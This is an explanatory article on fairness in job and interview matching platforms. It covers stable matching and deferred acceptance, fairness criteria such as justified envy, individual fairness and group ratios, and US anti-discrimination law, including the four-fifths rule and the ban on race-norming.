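# Fairness in the design of job and interview matching platforms

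## How does a job-matching platform decide who meets whom?

A job-matching platform connects people looking for work with employers who have vacancies. The term covers commercial job boards such as Indeed and LinkedIn, the application portals of large employers, and national clearinghouses that assign thousands of graduates to posts on a single day. These services range from job boards, which mostly decide what people see, to clearinghouses, which decide where they work. All of them allocate something scarce by a rule, whether or not it is written down.

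### From advert to offer

Attention runs short first, then interviews, and finally the job itself. A visitor to a job site may see a dozen adverts and recommendations, and each takes a slot that another vacancy could have had. Searching makes attention scarcer still, because a candidate searching vacancies or a recruiter searching CVs gets a ranked list, and readers tend to start at the top and stop well before the end. Exposure is the attention that a candidate or vacancy gets from its positions in such lists. Interviews are scarce because they take staff time, so an employer with four hundred applications may hold only ten.

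Early losses are hard to detect because someone who never saw the advert does not appear in the employer's records as a rejected applicant. Small gaps also compound across stages. If one group of candidates gets through each of these four stages at 90 per cent of another group's rate, it will receive offers at about 66 per cent of the other group's rate.

### Open boards and central matches

An open job board directly influences only the early stages of matching. It can put a vacancy at the top of someone's feed, but candidates choose where to apply, and employers interview and hire on their own schedule. If the board steers everyone towards the same attractive vacancy, it causes congestion, where one employer gets more applications than it can read and others get too few.

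A centralised match handles the last stage. Candidates and employers submit ranked lists, and a fixed procedure turns the lists into assignments. The best-known example is run by the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which places new doctors in American residencies, the hospital jobs in which they complete their training. In March 2026 the match offered 44,344 positions, and 48,050 applicants submitted a final ranked list, according to the American Medical Association's *Largest Match Day on record* (2026). Governments use central allocation too. *Minimalist Market Design* (Sönmez, 2023) discusses public jobs in India and the assignment of future US Army officers to branches of the service.

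Even a central match does not determine who applies where or who interviews whom. According to the NRMP's *How a Match Works*, residency applicants and hospitals rank each other only after applications and interviews. The number of interviews each side can manage therefore limits which matches are possible.

American medicine turned to a clearinghouse because its open market had broken down, as Roth (2007) recounts in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*. From 1900 to 1945, hospitals competed for students by hiring earlier and earlier, until students commonly had a job almost two years before they graduated. Medical schools then agreed to withhold information about students until a set date. This stopped the early hiring, but a hospital whose first choices turned it down often found that its next choices had already accepted other jobs. Hospitals therefore began to demand immediate answers, and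 students had to reply before they knew what other offers might come. People missed agreements they would have liked and broke some they had made. The first central match followed in 1952.

Two neighbouring fields study how to turn many people's lists into one assignment. Social choice examines how to combine individual preferences or judgments into a collective decision, and which combinations of reasonable-sounding conditions no rule can meet. Mechanism design starts from a desired result and looks for rules that will produce it when people act in their own interest and know things the organiser does not.

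### Stable matchings

A matching assigns candidates to employers without exceeding the number each can take. It cannot always give everyone what they want. Gale and Shapley (2013) show this in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, first published in 1962, with an example of two applicants and two colleges. Each applicant prefers a different college, and each college prefers the applicant who would rather go to the other one, so someone is disappointed under any assignment.

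So they ask for something weaker, a stable matching. A matching is stable if nobody gets a partner they find unacceptable and there is no blocking pair, meaning a candidate and an employer who would both rather have each other than what the matching gives them. The practical concern is that a blocking pair would both gain by arranging a job outside the clearinghouse and could do so with a phone call, and the official result would then start to unravel. Whether a stable matching is also fair is a separate question.

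There is some evidence that stability matters in practice. In the 1960s the British market for young doctors also began hiring earlier and earlier, and regions of the National Health Service responded by setting up their own matches, each with a different procedure. Roth reports that most of the unstable procedures failed and the regions dropped them, while the stable ones survived. The regions differed in other ways that could have affected these outcomes, so researchers later compared stable and unstable procedures in the laboratory.

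### Deferred acceptance, step by step

Gale and Shapley proved that a stable matching always exists by giving a procedure, deferred acceptance, that finds one. One side proposes, and the other tentatively holds the best proposals it receives. When candidates propose, the procedure works as follows.

1. Every candidate applies to the employer at the top of their list.
2. Each employer sets aside anyone it finds unacceptable. If it has *q* places, it holds the *q* applicants it ranks highest, or all of them if there are fewer, and rejects the rest.
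3. Every candidate who has just had a rejection applies to the next employer on their list. A candidate who has reached the end of the list stops.
4. Each employer compares the new applicants with the ones it already holds, keeps the best *q* from the whole group and rejects the others. It may drop someone it has held for several rounds.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until there are no new applications. Each employer then hires the people it is holding.

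The procedure must end, because nobody applies to the same employer twice. The result must also be stable. If a candidate prefers another employer to the one they got, they must already have applied there. That employer rejected them because it found them unacceptable or had filled its places with people it ranks higher. It replaces anyone it has accepted only with candidates it ranks higher, so it still would not want the candidate it rejected.

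American clinical psychologists once tried something very like this by telephone. According to Roth, employers made offers from nine in the morning on "selection day", and a candidate could hold only one at a time. The market closed at four in the afternoon, whether or not employers had finished making offers, so employers sought promises from candidates that they would accept at once, and often made their offers to those who promised. The profession moved to a central clearinghouse in 1999. Computers remove the problem of this time limit because they can run every round from lists that people submit beforehand.

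### One market, two directions

Which side proposes can change every match. An example adapted from Gale and Shapley, with candidates and employers in place of marriage partners, has three candidates, *a*, *b* and *c*, and three employers, X, Y and Z, with one place each.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate *a* | X | Y | Z |
| Candidate *b* | Y | Z | X |
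| Candidate *c* | Z | X | Y |
| Employer X | *b* | *c* | *a* |
| Employer Y | *c* | *a* | *b* |
| Employer Z | *a* | *b* | *c* |

When the candidates propose, *a* applies to X, *b* to Y and *c* to Z in the first round. Each employer holds its only applicant, so no one is rejected and the procedure stops. Every candidate gets their first choice, while every employer gets the candidate it ranked last.

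If the employers propose instead, X makes an offer to *b*, Y to *c* and Z to *a*. Again no candidate has two offers to compare, so the process stops after one round. This time every employer gets its first choice and every candidate gets their last.

Both results are stable because no candidate wants to move in the first and no employer wants to change in the second, so neither can have a blocking pair. A third stable matching puts *a* at Y, *b* at Z and *c* at X, which gives all six their second choice. Candidate *a* would prefer X, but X prefers *c*, and the other two candidates are likewise turned down by their first choices. The remaining three matchings are unstable. If *a* goes to X, *b* to Z and *c* to Y, for instance, *c* and X prefer each other to their assigned matches.

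Neither version of deferred acceptance ever finds the compromise. Each goes straight to one end of the range.

### What the procedure guarantees

Whenever preferences are strict, meaning that nobody is indifferent between two options, each member of the proposing side does at least as well as in any other stable matching. Gale and Shapley argue that, when candidates propose, no employer ever rejects someone it could have had in a stable matching. If this did happen, then at the first such rejection the employer would be holding a full set of people it ranks higher, each of whom prefers it to any other employer they could have in a stable matching. A stable matching that gave the rejected candidate the job would have to send one of those people somewhere worse. That person and the employer would then be a blocking pair, so the matching would not be stable after all. The best stable matching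 for candidates is also the worst one for employers.

"Best" here means best among stable matchings, and Roth gives an example in which candidates would do better under an unstable one. Candidate *d* ranks employers V, U, W, while *e* and *f* both rank them U, V, W. Employers U and W rank the candidates *d*, *e*, *f*, and V ranks them *f*, *d*, *e*. When candidates propose, *d* applies to V, while *e* and *f* apply to U, which rejects *f*. Then *f* applies to V, which drops *d*, and *d* applies to U, which drops *e*. V also rejects *e*, who ends up at W, with *d* at U and *f* at V. If *d* and *f* could swap jobs, both would have their first choice and *e* would be no worse off. But U prefers *e* to *f*, and *e* prefers U to W, so U and *e* would then be a blocking pair.

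The third guarantee is that the mechanism is strategy-proof for one side, meaning nobody on that side can gain by misreporting their preferences. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for candidates when candidates propose. They can rank their favorite jobs first without risk, because a rejection doesn't hurt their chances with the jobs further down their list. Roth also explains that no mechanism that always produces a stable matching can be strategy-proof for both sides.

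The three-by-three example shows how employers can gain by misreporting their preferences when candidates propose. X would be matched with *a* if it reported its preferences honestly, but it lists *a* as unacceptable. Rejected by X, *a* applies to Y, which drops *b*. Then *b* applies to Z, which drops *c*, and *c* applies to X. Everyone now has their second choice, which is one place better for X. If X lists only *b*, it rejects *c* too, and the rejections continue until *b* applies to X. X's shorter list then gives all three employers their first choice. This strategy requires knowledge of other people's preferences that a real employer may not have, and an employer that guesses wrong can end up with an empty post.

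Roth shows that no stable mechanism is strategy-proof for employers with several positions to fill, even if the employers make the proposals. In job markets, then, a stable mechanism can be strategy-proof only for candidates, and only if they make the proposals.

The procedure that the American residency match adopted in 1952 was equivalent to deferred acceptance with hospitals proposing. By the mid-1990s a crisis of confidence had developed over whether it served students properly, and Roth led a redesign. Since 1998 the match has used what *The Matching Algorithm*, an NRMP guide, calls an "applicant-proposing" method. On the evidence, the change affected results less than the small example suggests. Roth and Elliott Peranson, who designed the new version together, found that the set of stable matchings in this market was small, and that hospitals had very few opportunities to gain by misreporting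 their preferences. Most applicants listed no more than fifteen programmes, and Roth reports computations in which the set of stable matchings shrinks as a market grows if lists stay short. Who proposes therefore matters much less in a big market with short lists than in one where people rank many options and disagree about them.

### The rural hospitals theorem

Rural hospitals in the United States often could not fill their residency posts. During the redesign people asked whether a new procedure could help, but no procedure that produces a stable matching could fill more of these posts. Under the rural hospitals theorem, every stable matching employs the same candidates and fills the same number of posts at each employer. An employer with an empty post in one stable matching gets the same people in all of them. The theorem assumes that preferences are strict and that how an employer ranks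 individuals does not depend on whom else it hires.

When each employer has one place, we can prove the first part by counting. No candidate does worse in the best stable matching for candidates than in any other stable matching, so everyone who has a job in the other matching also has one in the candidates' best. No employer does better in the candidates' best than in the other matching, so every employer that fills its post in the candidates' best also fills it in the other. The candidates' best therefore has at least as many employed people as the other matching and at most as many filled posts. Since each filled post means one employed person, the numbers must be equal, and the same people have jobs and the same posts are filled in both matchings.

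Choosing a different stable matching can change which job someone gets, but never who goes without a job. Anyone who wants to help the people left without one has to change the number of posts, change what people put on their lists, or give up stability.

Many applicants and positions can go unmatched. In 2026 the residency match placed a little over 38,000 applicants (NRMP, 2026), leaving unplaced roughly ten thousand others who had submitted a list. It also left 2,862 positions in 941 programmes empty (NRMP, *November 2026 Illuminator Newsletter*, 2026). In a stable match, this can happen only if no unplaced applicant and programme with a vacancy had both listed each other. A follow-up round offered 2,581 of the empty positions to eligible applicants, giving both sides a second chance to list each other.

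When couples look for jobs near each other, a stable matching may not exist. Roth gives an example from Bettina Klaus and Flip Klijn with two hospitals, each with one post, a couple and a single doctor. The couple will accept only both posts together, and the single doctor prefers the first hospital to the second. The first hospital prefers one partner to the single doctor, while the second prefers the single doctor to the other partner. If the couple takes both posts, the second hospital and the single doctor would rather match with each other. But if the single doctor takes the second hospital's post, the first hospital's post is empty, so the doctor moves there. The couple and both hospitals would then prefer that the couple take both posts again, so no matching is stable. Even in markets with couples where stable matchings do exist, different stable matchings can leave different people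 without jobs.

When Roth took on the redesign of the residency match, more than a thousand people a year were entering it as members of couples, so there was a real worry that it might fail to find a stable matching. The new procedure deals with blocking pairs one at a time as couples create them, and in use it has very rarely failed to find a stable matching. When Roth and Peranson compared the applicant-proposing and hospital-proposing versions on that market, about one position in 100,000 was filled under one version but empty under the other.

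## When is a match fair, and can a stable match be unfair?

Stability removes the incentive to bypass the clearinghouse, but it doesn't depend on why employers rank candidates as they do. People usually expect more from a fair match. Researchers have defined fairness in several ways, some very close to stability and others hard to combine with it.

### Justified envy

According to Hamdan's *Very Justified Envy* (2026), the standard test of a fair match has been the absence of justified envy since a 2003 paper on school places by Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Tayfun Sönmez. A candidate has justified envy when they prefer a job held by someone the employer ranks below them. The test counts only justified envy because when two people both want the same job most, giving it to either leaves the other envious. Avoiding all envy is a more realistic goal for recommendations, which a platform can share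 out.

Anyone with justified envy forms a blocking pair with the employer they want, since that employer would swap a current hire for them. Not every blocking pair involves justified envy, as *Envy-freeness and Relaxed Stability under lower quotas* (2019) notes, because a blocking pair can also come from an empty post. A matching in which nobody is hired has no justified envy. *Envy-free Matchings in Bipartite Graphs and their Applications to Fair Division* (2019) describes a stable matching as one with no justified envy and no waste, where waste means that a candidate would rather work for an employer that still has a vacancy.

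This difference matters for rural hospitals that struggle to fill their posts. Suppose a city hospital has two posts, a rural hospital has one that the health service insists on filling, and the only two doctors both prefer the city. The city hospital would take both but ranks the first doctor higher. Sending the second doctor to the rural hospital is unstable, because that doctor would rather take the empty city post and the city hospital would accept them. But it creates no justified envy, because the city hospital ranks the doctor it did take above the one sent away. An organiser who gives up stability can therefore sometimes fill unpopular posts without passing anyone over for a lower-ranked rival. When several hospitals each have a minimum number of doctors to be met, however, there may be no assignment that meets every minimum without justified envy.

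Ruling out justified envy can also leave some candidates with worse matches than they could otherwise have had. In Roth's example, the swap that would have helped *d* and *f* without harming *e* would also have given *e* justified envy of *f*. Employer U ranks *e* only one place above *f*, so an organiser might be willing to overlook that envy. Hamdan studies a rule like this, in which envy counts only if the envious person ranks more than *k* places above the person who has the job. In simulations with random preferences, small values of *k* produced most of the available gain in first choices. But with *n* candidates, if *k* is less than *n* − 2, there are markets in which every matching that avoids such envy could be improved for some candidates without harming the others. Hamdan's mechanism is also strategy-proof only when it coincides with deferred acceptance, and the simulations assume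 that people report their preferences truthfully.

The test for justified envy takes the employer's ranking as given. In school choice, the ranking often comes from public rules, such as how near a child lives, and parents can challenge those rules. In hiring, it is usually the employer's judgment. Suppose an interviewer marks down everyone from one neighbourhood by a fifth. A candidate who deserved 80 points gets 64 and loses the job to someone with 70. Because the employer ranks the rejected candidate lower, that candidate's envy does not count as justified, and the matching passes the test.

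Stability can even force an unfair result. Karni, Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *On Fairness and Stability in Two-Sided Matchings*, consider a hospital that every doctor ranks first and that favours members of one group out of prejudice. Every stable matching must give the post to a member of that group, because otherwise the hospital and someone it favours would form a blocking pair. The absence of justified envy therefore protects candidates only to the extent that employers rank them fairly.

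### Fairness between candidates and employers

We can compare the three stable matchings in the earlier three-by-three example by adding up the ranks on each side. A first choice counts as 1, a second as 2 and a third as 3, so lower totals are better.

| Stable matching | Candidates' total | Employers' total | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates propose | 3 | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| Compromise (all second choices) | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
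| Employers propose | 9 | 3 | 12 | 6 |

An egalitarian stable matching has the smallest sum. Despite its name, this criterion does not measure how the burden is divided between the two sides, and here all three matchings tie. A sex-equal stable matching, named after the marriage version of the problem, has the smallest difference between the two totals. Here, that is the compromise. A balanced stable matching makes the larger of the two totals as small as possible. Here, that is also the compromise, but *Balanced Stable Marriage* (2017) cites a family of markets in which no stable matching is both balanced and sex-equal.

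*On Treewidth and Stable Marriage* (2017) reports that a computer can find an egalitarian stable matching in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the market's size. By contrast, Kato proved that the sex-equal problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would also solve a huge family of problems for which no such method is known. McDermid and Irving showed that even when nobody lists more than three partners, deciding whether some stable matching has a difference of exactly zero is NP-complete. The balanced problem is also NP-complete, according to *Computational Complexity of Stable Marriage and Stable Roommates and Their Variants* (2019).

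These results describe the worst case, and some markets are easier. *Fair Stable Matching Meets Correlated Preferences* (2022) lists several kinds, including markets in which everyone on one side has the same preferences. Markets of that last kind have only one stable matching, so there is no need to choose among several.

Candidates can also manipulate a rule that picks the compromise. If candidate *a* lists only employer X, the only stable matching left is the one that gives every candidate their first choice. The rule must then choose it, and *a* gets their first choice instead of their second. Candidate-proposing deferred acceptance gives *a* no reason to do this. It is also not obvious that a firm's disappointment with its third-choice recruit should count as much as a person's disappointment with a third-choice job. In large markets with short preference lists, the choice among stable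 matchings may make very little difference to either side.

### Similar candidates, similar chances

Another approach compares candidates with each other. Individual fairness is the requirement that similar candidates receive similar chances, and Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave it a precise form. They assume a measure *d*(*x*, *y*), between 0 and 1, of how different two people are for the task at hand. A procedure *M* gives each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and it is fair if, for every pair of people,

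D(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*).

Here D is the statistical distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of an interview may differ by at most ten percentage points. This is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much outcomes can differ for a given distance between applicants.

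The condition depends on someone supplying a good measure of difference, and a prejudiced measure would make a prejudiced procedure look fair. The condition also does not guarantee that groups do equally well. Dwork and colleagues show that equal rates follow when the two groups are similar enough as populations under the measure. Otherwise, an organiser who wants equal rates has to impose them separately.

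Individual fairness usually requires lotteries. If two equally good candidates want one job, only a lottery can fill it while giving them equal chances. Devic, Kempe and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in Matching under Uncertainty*, point out that the problem arises even when places are plentiful. Candidates may range from someone who clearly should be accepted to someone who clearly should not, with each very similar to the next. A rule without chance must switch from yes to no somewhere in that range, so it treats two nearly identical candidates in opposite ways. A lottery can instead lower the probability of acceptance a little at each step.

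In matching, similar candidates may want different jobs, so Karni and colleagues use a weaker requirement called preference-informed individual fairness. For any two doctors *i* and *j*, *i* must like their own lottery at least as much as some lottery within distance *d*(*i*, *j*) of *j*'s. This allows *i*'s lottery to be quite different from *j*'s, provided that *i* likes it at least as much. Doctor *i* likes one lottery at least as much as another if it gives *i* at least as high a chance of a first choice, of one of the top two choices, and so on down the list.

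Most of their results are for a simple kind of measure, in which the distance between any two doctors is either 0 or 1. This sorts the doctors into clusters of equals, and fairness means that no doctor envies the lottery of another in the same cluster. They also define strictly fair employer preferences, under which a hospital may rank the clusters in any order but must be indifferent between doctors within a cluster.

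Karni and colleagues show that deferred acceptance can give unfair results even when the rankings are fair and coin tosses break the ties. In their example, relabelled here, doctors *g* and *h* are equals and *k* is alone in a separate cluster.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor *g* | P | Q | R |
| Doctor *h* | P | R | Q |
| Doctor *k* | R | P | Q |

Hospitals P and Q prefer *k* to *g* and *h*, and R prefers both *g* and *h* to *k*. Each hospital tosses a coin to order *g* and *h*. When the doctors propose, *g* and *h* both apply to P, while *k* applies to R. If *h* wins the toss at P, *g* moves on to Q and the procedure stops, with *h* at P and *k* at R. If *g* wins, *h* applies to R, which drops *k*. Then *k* applies to P, which drops *g*, and *g* ends up at Q despite winning the toss. So *h* gets P half the time and *g* never does, although the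 two are equals, both want P most and P treats them identically.

Karni and colleagues prove that fairness and stability are compatible when doctors fall into clusters and every hospital's preferences are strictly fair. Their algorithms find a lottery that meets both requirements up to an error as small as the organiser likes, and one version meets the fairness one exactly. In the version where doctors propose, they offer hospitals shares of probability. Each hospital works down its list of clusters, sharing its post as evenly as it can within each, and doctors offer any rejected share to their next choice.

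In the example, P at first gives *g* and *h* half each. Then *h* takes the rejected half to R, where it displaces half of *k*'s share, and *k* takes that to P. The process continues until *k* has practically all of P, *h* has R and *g* has Q. This outcome is fair, but it doesn't help *g*, who would have got Q anyway, while *h* and *k* each lose a half chance of their first choice. Philosophers call this levelling down. It is unavoidable here if the match must be stable, because no stable matching puts *g* at P. People who think that fairness should benefit whoever was treated unfairly may reasonably prefer the original lottery.

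The existence result depends heavily on its assumptions. If hospitals' preferences are unfair, Karni and colleagues relax stability so that a hospital cannot object to a match merely because it wants someone else from the same cluster. They prove that even then, no procedure of the deferred-acceptance type always finds a fair and stable lottery. Suppose a hospital ranks four doctors *j*, *k*, *i*, *l*, where *i* and *j* are equals and so are *k* and *l*. Doctors *i* and *k* apply first. If *j* is going to apply later, the hospital should keep half the post for *i*, since fairness lets it hire *j* only if *i* has the same chance. If *j* never applies, it should take *k*. The hospital must respond to *i* and *k* before it knows whether *j* will apply. They find a similar result when distances can lie between 0 and 1, even if the hospitals' preferences are individually fair. Both results apply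 only to procedures that work through proposals round by round, so a different kind of algorithm might do better.

Strictly fair preferences can occur in practice. Karni and colleagues mention that Israel's system for assigning medical graduates to internships does not let hospitals rank the graduates, which amounts to putting them all in one cluster.

### When merit is uncertain

Devic and colleagues think preference-informed fairness allows too much. If two equally qualified applicants want different jobs, both could have their first choice, but preference-informed fairness also permits a coin toss over who gets which job, because it gives them identical chances. Devic and colleagues start instead from merit, meaning how good a candidate would be at a particular job. Employers never observe merit directly. Interviews, grades and perhaps a machine-learning score give them at best a probability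 distribution over merits.

Their first axiom covers the imaginary case in which everyone's merit is known exactly. If a job goes to someone with less merit for it than candidate *x*, then *x* must have a job that *x* prefers to that one. When there are as many jobs as candidates and everyone gets one, this is the same as stability, except that true merit replaces the employers' rankings.

The second axiom extends this to uncertainty. Its benchmark is a hypothetical procedure that draws everyone's merits from the distribution and runs candidate-proposing deferred acceptance on the result. Under this procedure, candidate *x* gets one of their top *k* choices with probability ℓ(*x*, *k*). The lottery actually used is *φ*-fair if it gives every candidate *x* a probability of at least *φ* · ℓ(*x*, *k*) of getting one of their top *k* choices, for every *k*. At *φ* = 1, nobody does worse because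 the organiser is unsure about them, and at *φ* = 0 there is no constraint.

An organiser who gets value μ(*x*, *y*) from putting candidate *x* in job *y* can then find the best fair lottery by solving a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The unknowns are the probabilities *p*(*x*, *y*) that *x* gets *y*.

- Maximise the sum of μ(*x*, *y*) · *p*(*x*, *y*) over all candidates and jobs.
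- For every candidate *x* and every *k*, the probabilities of *x*'s top *k* choices must add up to at least *φ* · ℓ(*x*, *k*).
- The probabilities must add up to 1 for each candidate and for each job, and none may be negative.

A theorem by Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann guarantees that the organiser can turn any such table of probabilities into a lottery over actual matchings.

Suppose candidates A and B compete for one job, and A has a 0.6 probability of being the better one, given the evidence. The loser gets a dummy job, which Devic and colleagues use to handle unequal numbers of candidates and jobs. Most employers would hire A every time they faced this evidence, leaving B no chance. Full fairness requires giving A the job with a probability of at least 0.6 and B with at least 0.4. These add up to 1, so the employer must use a lottery with exactly those probabilities. At *φ* =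 0.5, B must get a probability of at least 0.2, so an employer that prefers A can give A the other 0.8.

The lottery lowers the expected quality of the person hired. Always choosing A picks the better candidate 60 per cent of the time, while the lottery does so 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of the time. That could be a serious loss if the job is surgery. A might also object, since A can lose despite having the better evidence.

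Devic and colleagues reply that candidates should not bear the consequences of the organiser's uncertainty. Over a hundred vacancies like this one, always hiring A turns away the better candidate 40 times, and that candidate is always the one in B's position. The lottery turns away the better candidate 48 times on average, split evenly between candidates in A's position and those in B's. With two candidates, the lottery lowers the chance of picking the better one by at most 12.5 percentage points, and by almost nothing when the evidence is very weak or very strong. Whether the even split is worth the extra mistakes depends on how much a bad appointment matters, and an organiser can use *φ* to choose a compromise between the lottery and always hiring A.

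The loss of value from fairness can be smaller when there are many jobs and people want different ones, because several lotteries may then be fully fair and the organiser can pick the most valuable. Devic and colleagues tested this on ratings from a Czech dating site, with 100 users on each side. They compared their programme with a simpler method that randomises between the most valuable matching and a fully fair draw. Their programme did better at every level of fairness above zero. This result is encouraging about the mathematics but is little evidence of how the programme would work in hiring.

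People may also suspect that someone has rigged the lottery, especially when it happens once and a career depends on it. The lottery is only as fair as the estimates behind it, so if the evidence understates B's merit, B's 40 per cent is too low. Although the method uses deferred acceptance to work out what each candidate is owed, it doesn't guarantee a stable result. If B wins the draw, A and an employer that still thinks A is the better bet would both rather match with each other, so employers would have to commit to accepting the draw.

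### Equal rates and equal first choices

Group fairness compares outcomes across groups defined by a trait such as sex or race. The simplest measure is the representation ratio, which divides the lower group selection rate by the higher one, so 1 means equal rates. US employment guidelines use a similar measure, the impact ratio. But selection rates don't account for how much people wanted the jobs they got. *Centralized Selection with Preferences in the Presence of Biases* (Celis, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a second ratio, preference-based fairness, which compares the share of each group that gets its first choice.

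A stable match can be unfair. Suppose two groups of four candidates have the same true scores of 90, 80, 70 and 60, but biased evaluators multiply the second group's scores by 0.7, so they appear as 63, 56, 49 and 42. Two employers, North and South, have two places each, and all eight candidates prefer North. Both employers rank candidates by the scores they see. The table shows those scores, with the second group's in bold.

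| Rule | North hires | South hires | Selected from each group | First choices in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group rule | 90, 80 | 70, **63** | 3 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| Equal numbers overall | 90, 80 | **63**, **56** | 2 and 2 | 2 and 0 |
| Equal numbers at each employer | 90, **63** | 80, **56** | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 |

Matching equal numbers of people from each group overall gives a representation ratio of 1, even though nobody in the second group gets into North. If each employer takes equal numbers from each group, both ratios are 1.

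The matching that places equal numbers from each group at each employer is unstable under the scores employers see. The first-group candidate with 80 is at South, prefers North and ranks above someone North hired with 63. But the evaluation was biased and the person with 63 has a true score of 90, so the candidate with 80 has justified envy only under the biased scores. Under true scores, this matching is stable and the matching with no group rule is unstable.

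Celis and colleagues prove general results for a model like this, in which all employers use one central score and biased evaluators multiply one group's scores by a factor *β*. If the two groups are equal in size, the number of places equals the size of one group, and true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then in a large market the stable matching has a representation ratio of about *β* and a first-choice ratio of at most about *β*. At *β* = 0.5, the group whose scores are reduced has half the other group's chance of selection, but by their formula the total true quality of those selected falls by only about 4 per cent, so employers could easily fail to notice the bias from the results. If each employer selects from the groups in proportion to their size, both ratios come close to 1 in large markets and almost all of the lost quality is recovered, whatever the value of *β*.

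A simulation combined the real results of 384,977 students in the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology with simulated preferences over the 33 most sought-after courses, because the data did not include preferences. It compared groups by gender and by official birth category. With proportional numbers on each course, the first-choice ratio was at least 0.9. With proportional numbers only overall, the ratio was never above 0.5, and it was no better than with no group rule when students' preferences were fairly similar.

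The proofs assume that both groups have the same distribution of true scores and of preferences, but preferences, at least, often differ. Celis and colleagues give the example of historically Black colleges in the United States, which many Black students want to attend and few other students rank first. In simulations where the groups had different preferences, proportional numbers at each institution still kept the first-choice ratio at 0.75 or above.

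A less drastic option is to keep stability and choose the fairest of the stable matchings. Moramarco and Salman (2023), in *Equal opportunities in many-to-one matching markets*, do this with a linear programme that maximises a measure of equal opportunity subject to stability. This approach can help only when there is more than one stable matching. When every employer ranks candidates by the same score, as in the example with North and South, there is exactly one, so the organiser has no fairer stable matching to choose if the score is biased.

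## What does anti-discrimination law require and allow?

In the example with North and South, hiring equal numbers from each group at each employer undid the effect of biased scores. An American employer that did this would probably break the law, because it would be choosing some people because of their group. Keeping the biased scores might also break the law. Discrimination law limits both how a mechanism selects people and what results it produces, and changing the method to correct the results can be unlawful.

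### Inputs and outputs

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but excludes one group more than another without a good enough reason. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on job discrimination, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, while separate statutes cover age and disability. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for jobs that people without them were already doing well. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination.

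Suppose a mechanism gives a candidate with application *x* and group *g* an interview with probability *p*(*x*, *g*). Under the ban on disparate treatment, changing *g* while *x* stays the same must not change *p*. The test for disparate impact compares the average of *p* over all applicants in each group. A tool that never receives *g* will usually pass the first test, unless someone chose part of *x*, such as a postcode, to stand in for race. It can still fail the second test badly if the scores in *x* are biased.

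Unequal results alone are not illegal. Under Title VII, an applicant must identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would serve it as well. A lifting test that screens out more women than men might therefore be lawful for firefighters and unlawful for office staff. In age cases, the employer need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Under EU law, a practice that produces unequal results is lawful if the employer has a legitimate aim and its means are appropriate and necessary.

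### The four-fifths rule

The usual first check on outputs is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If 120 of 300 men and 60 of 200 women get interviews, the selection rates are 40 and 30 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, which is below four-fifths.

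A gap like this could be luck. To check, we can compare it with the gaps that chance would produce if both groups had the same underlying rate. With selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, group sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, and an overall rate *p*, the test statistic is

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)].

Here the overall rate is 180/500 = 0.36, and *z* is 0.10 / 0.0438, or about 2.28. Chance alone would produce a value beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5 per cent of the time. Courts often look for a gap of two standard deviations, which is roughly the same threshold, or three, which is stricter.

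| Applicants | Interviewed | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 men, 200 women | 120 and 60 | 0.75 | 2.28 |
| 30 men, 20 women | 12 and 6 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 men, 10,000 women | 5,000 and 4,800 | 0.96 | 2.83 |

The small employer in the second row fails the four-fifths rule, but its gap could easily be due to chance. The large employer in the third row passes, although chance is an unlikely explanation for its gap. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically significant and matters in practice, and a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small. The ratio can also hide a large difference in failure rates when most people pass. If 98 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women pass a screen, the ratio is 0.92, yet women are five times as likely to fail.

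Whether a process passes the rule also depends on which stages are measured. Because small gaps compound, every stage can pass while the process as a whole fails. A process can also pass as a whole when one stage fails. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 per cent of black candidates and 80 per cent of white candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23 per cent of all the black candidates and 14 per cent of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that this final result did not excuse the test, because Title VII also protects the individuals who failed it. A platform therefore cannot rely on a later stage to make up for a biased earlier one.

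### Which corrections US law allows

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results of employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to race-norming, in which the US Employment Service reported aptitude scores as percentiles within the candidate's own racial group. The ban has no exception for adjustments that make scores more accurate, so even if evaluators have multiplied one group's scores by 0.7, an employer may not divide them by 0.7 to correct the error. It is less clear whether a score that software computes from a CV is an employment test.

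An employer can group nearby scores into bands and treat the scores within each band as equal for everyone. A federal appeals court accepted this in 2001 for promotions in Chicago's fire department, reasoning that bands remove meaningless distinctions. The court added that bands adopted to raise one race's scores would be race-norming.

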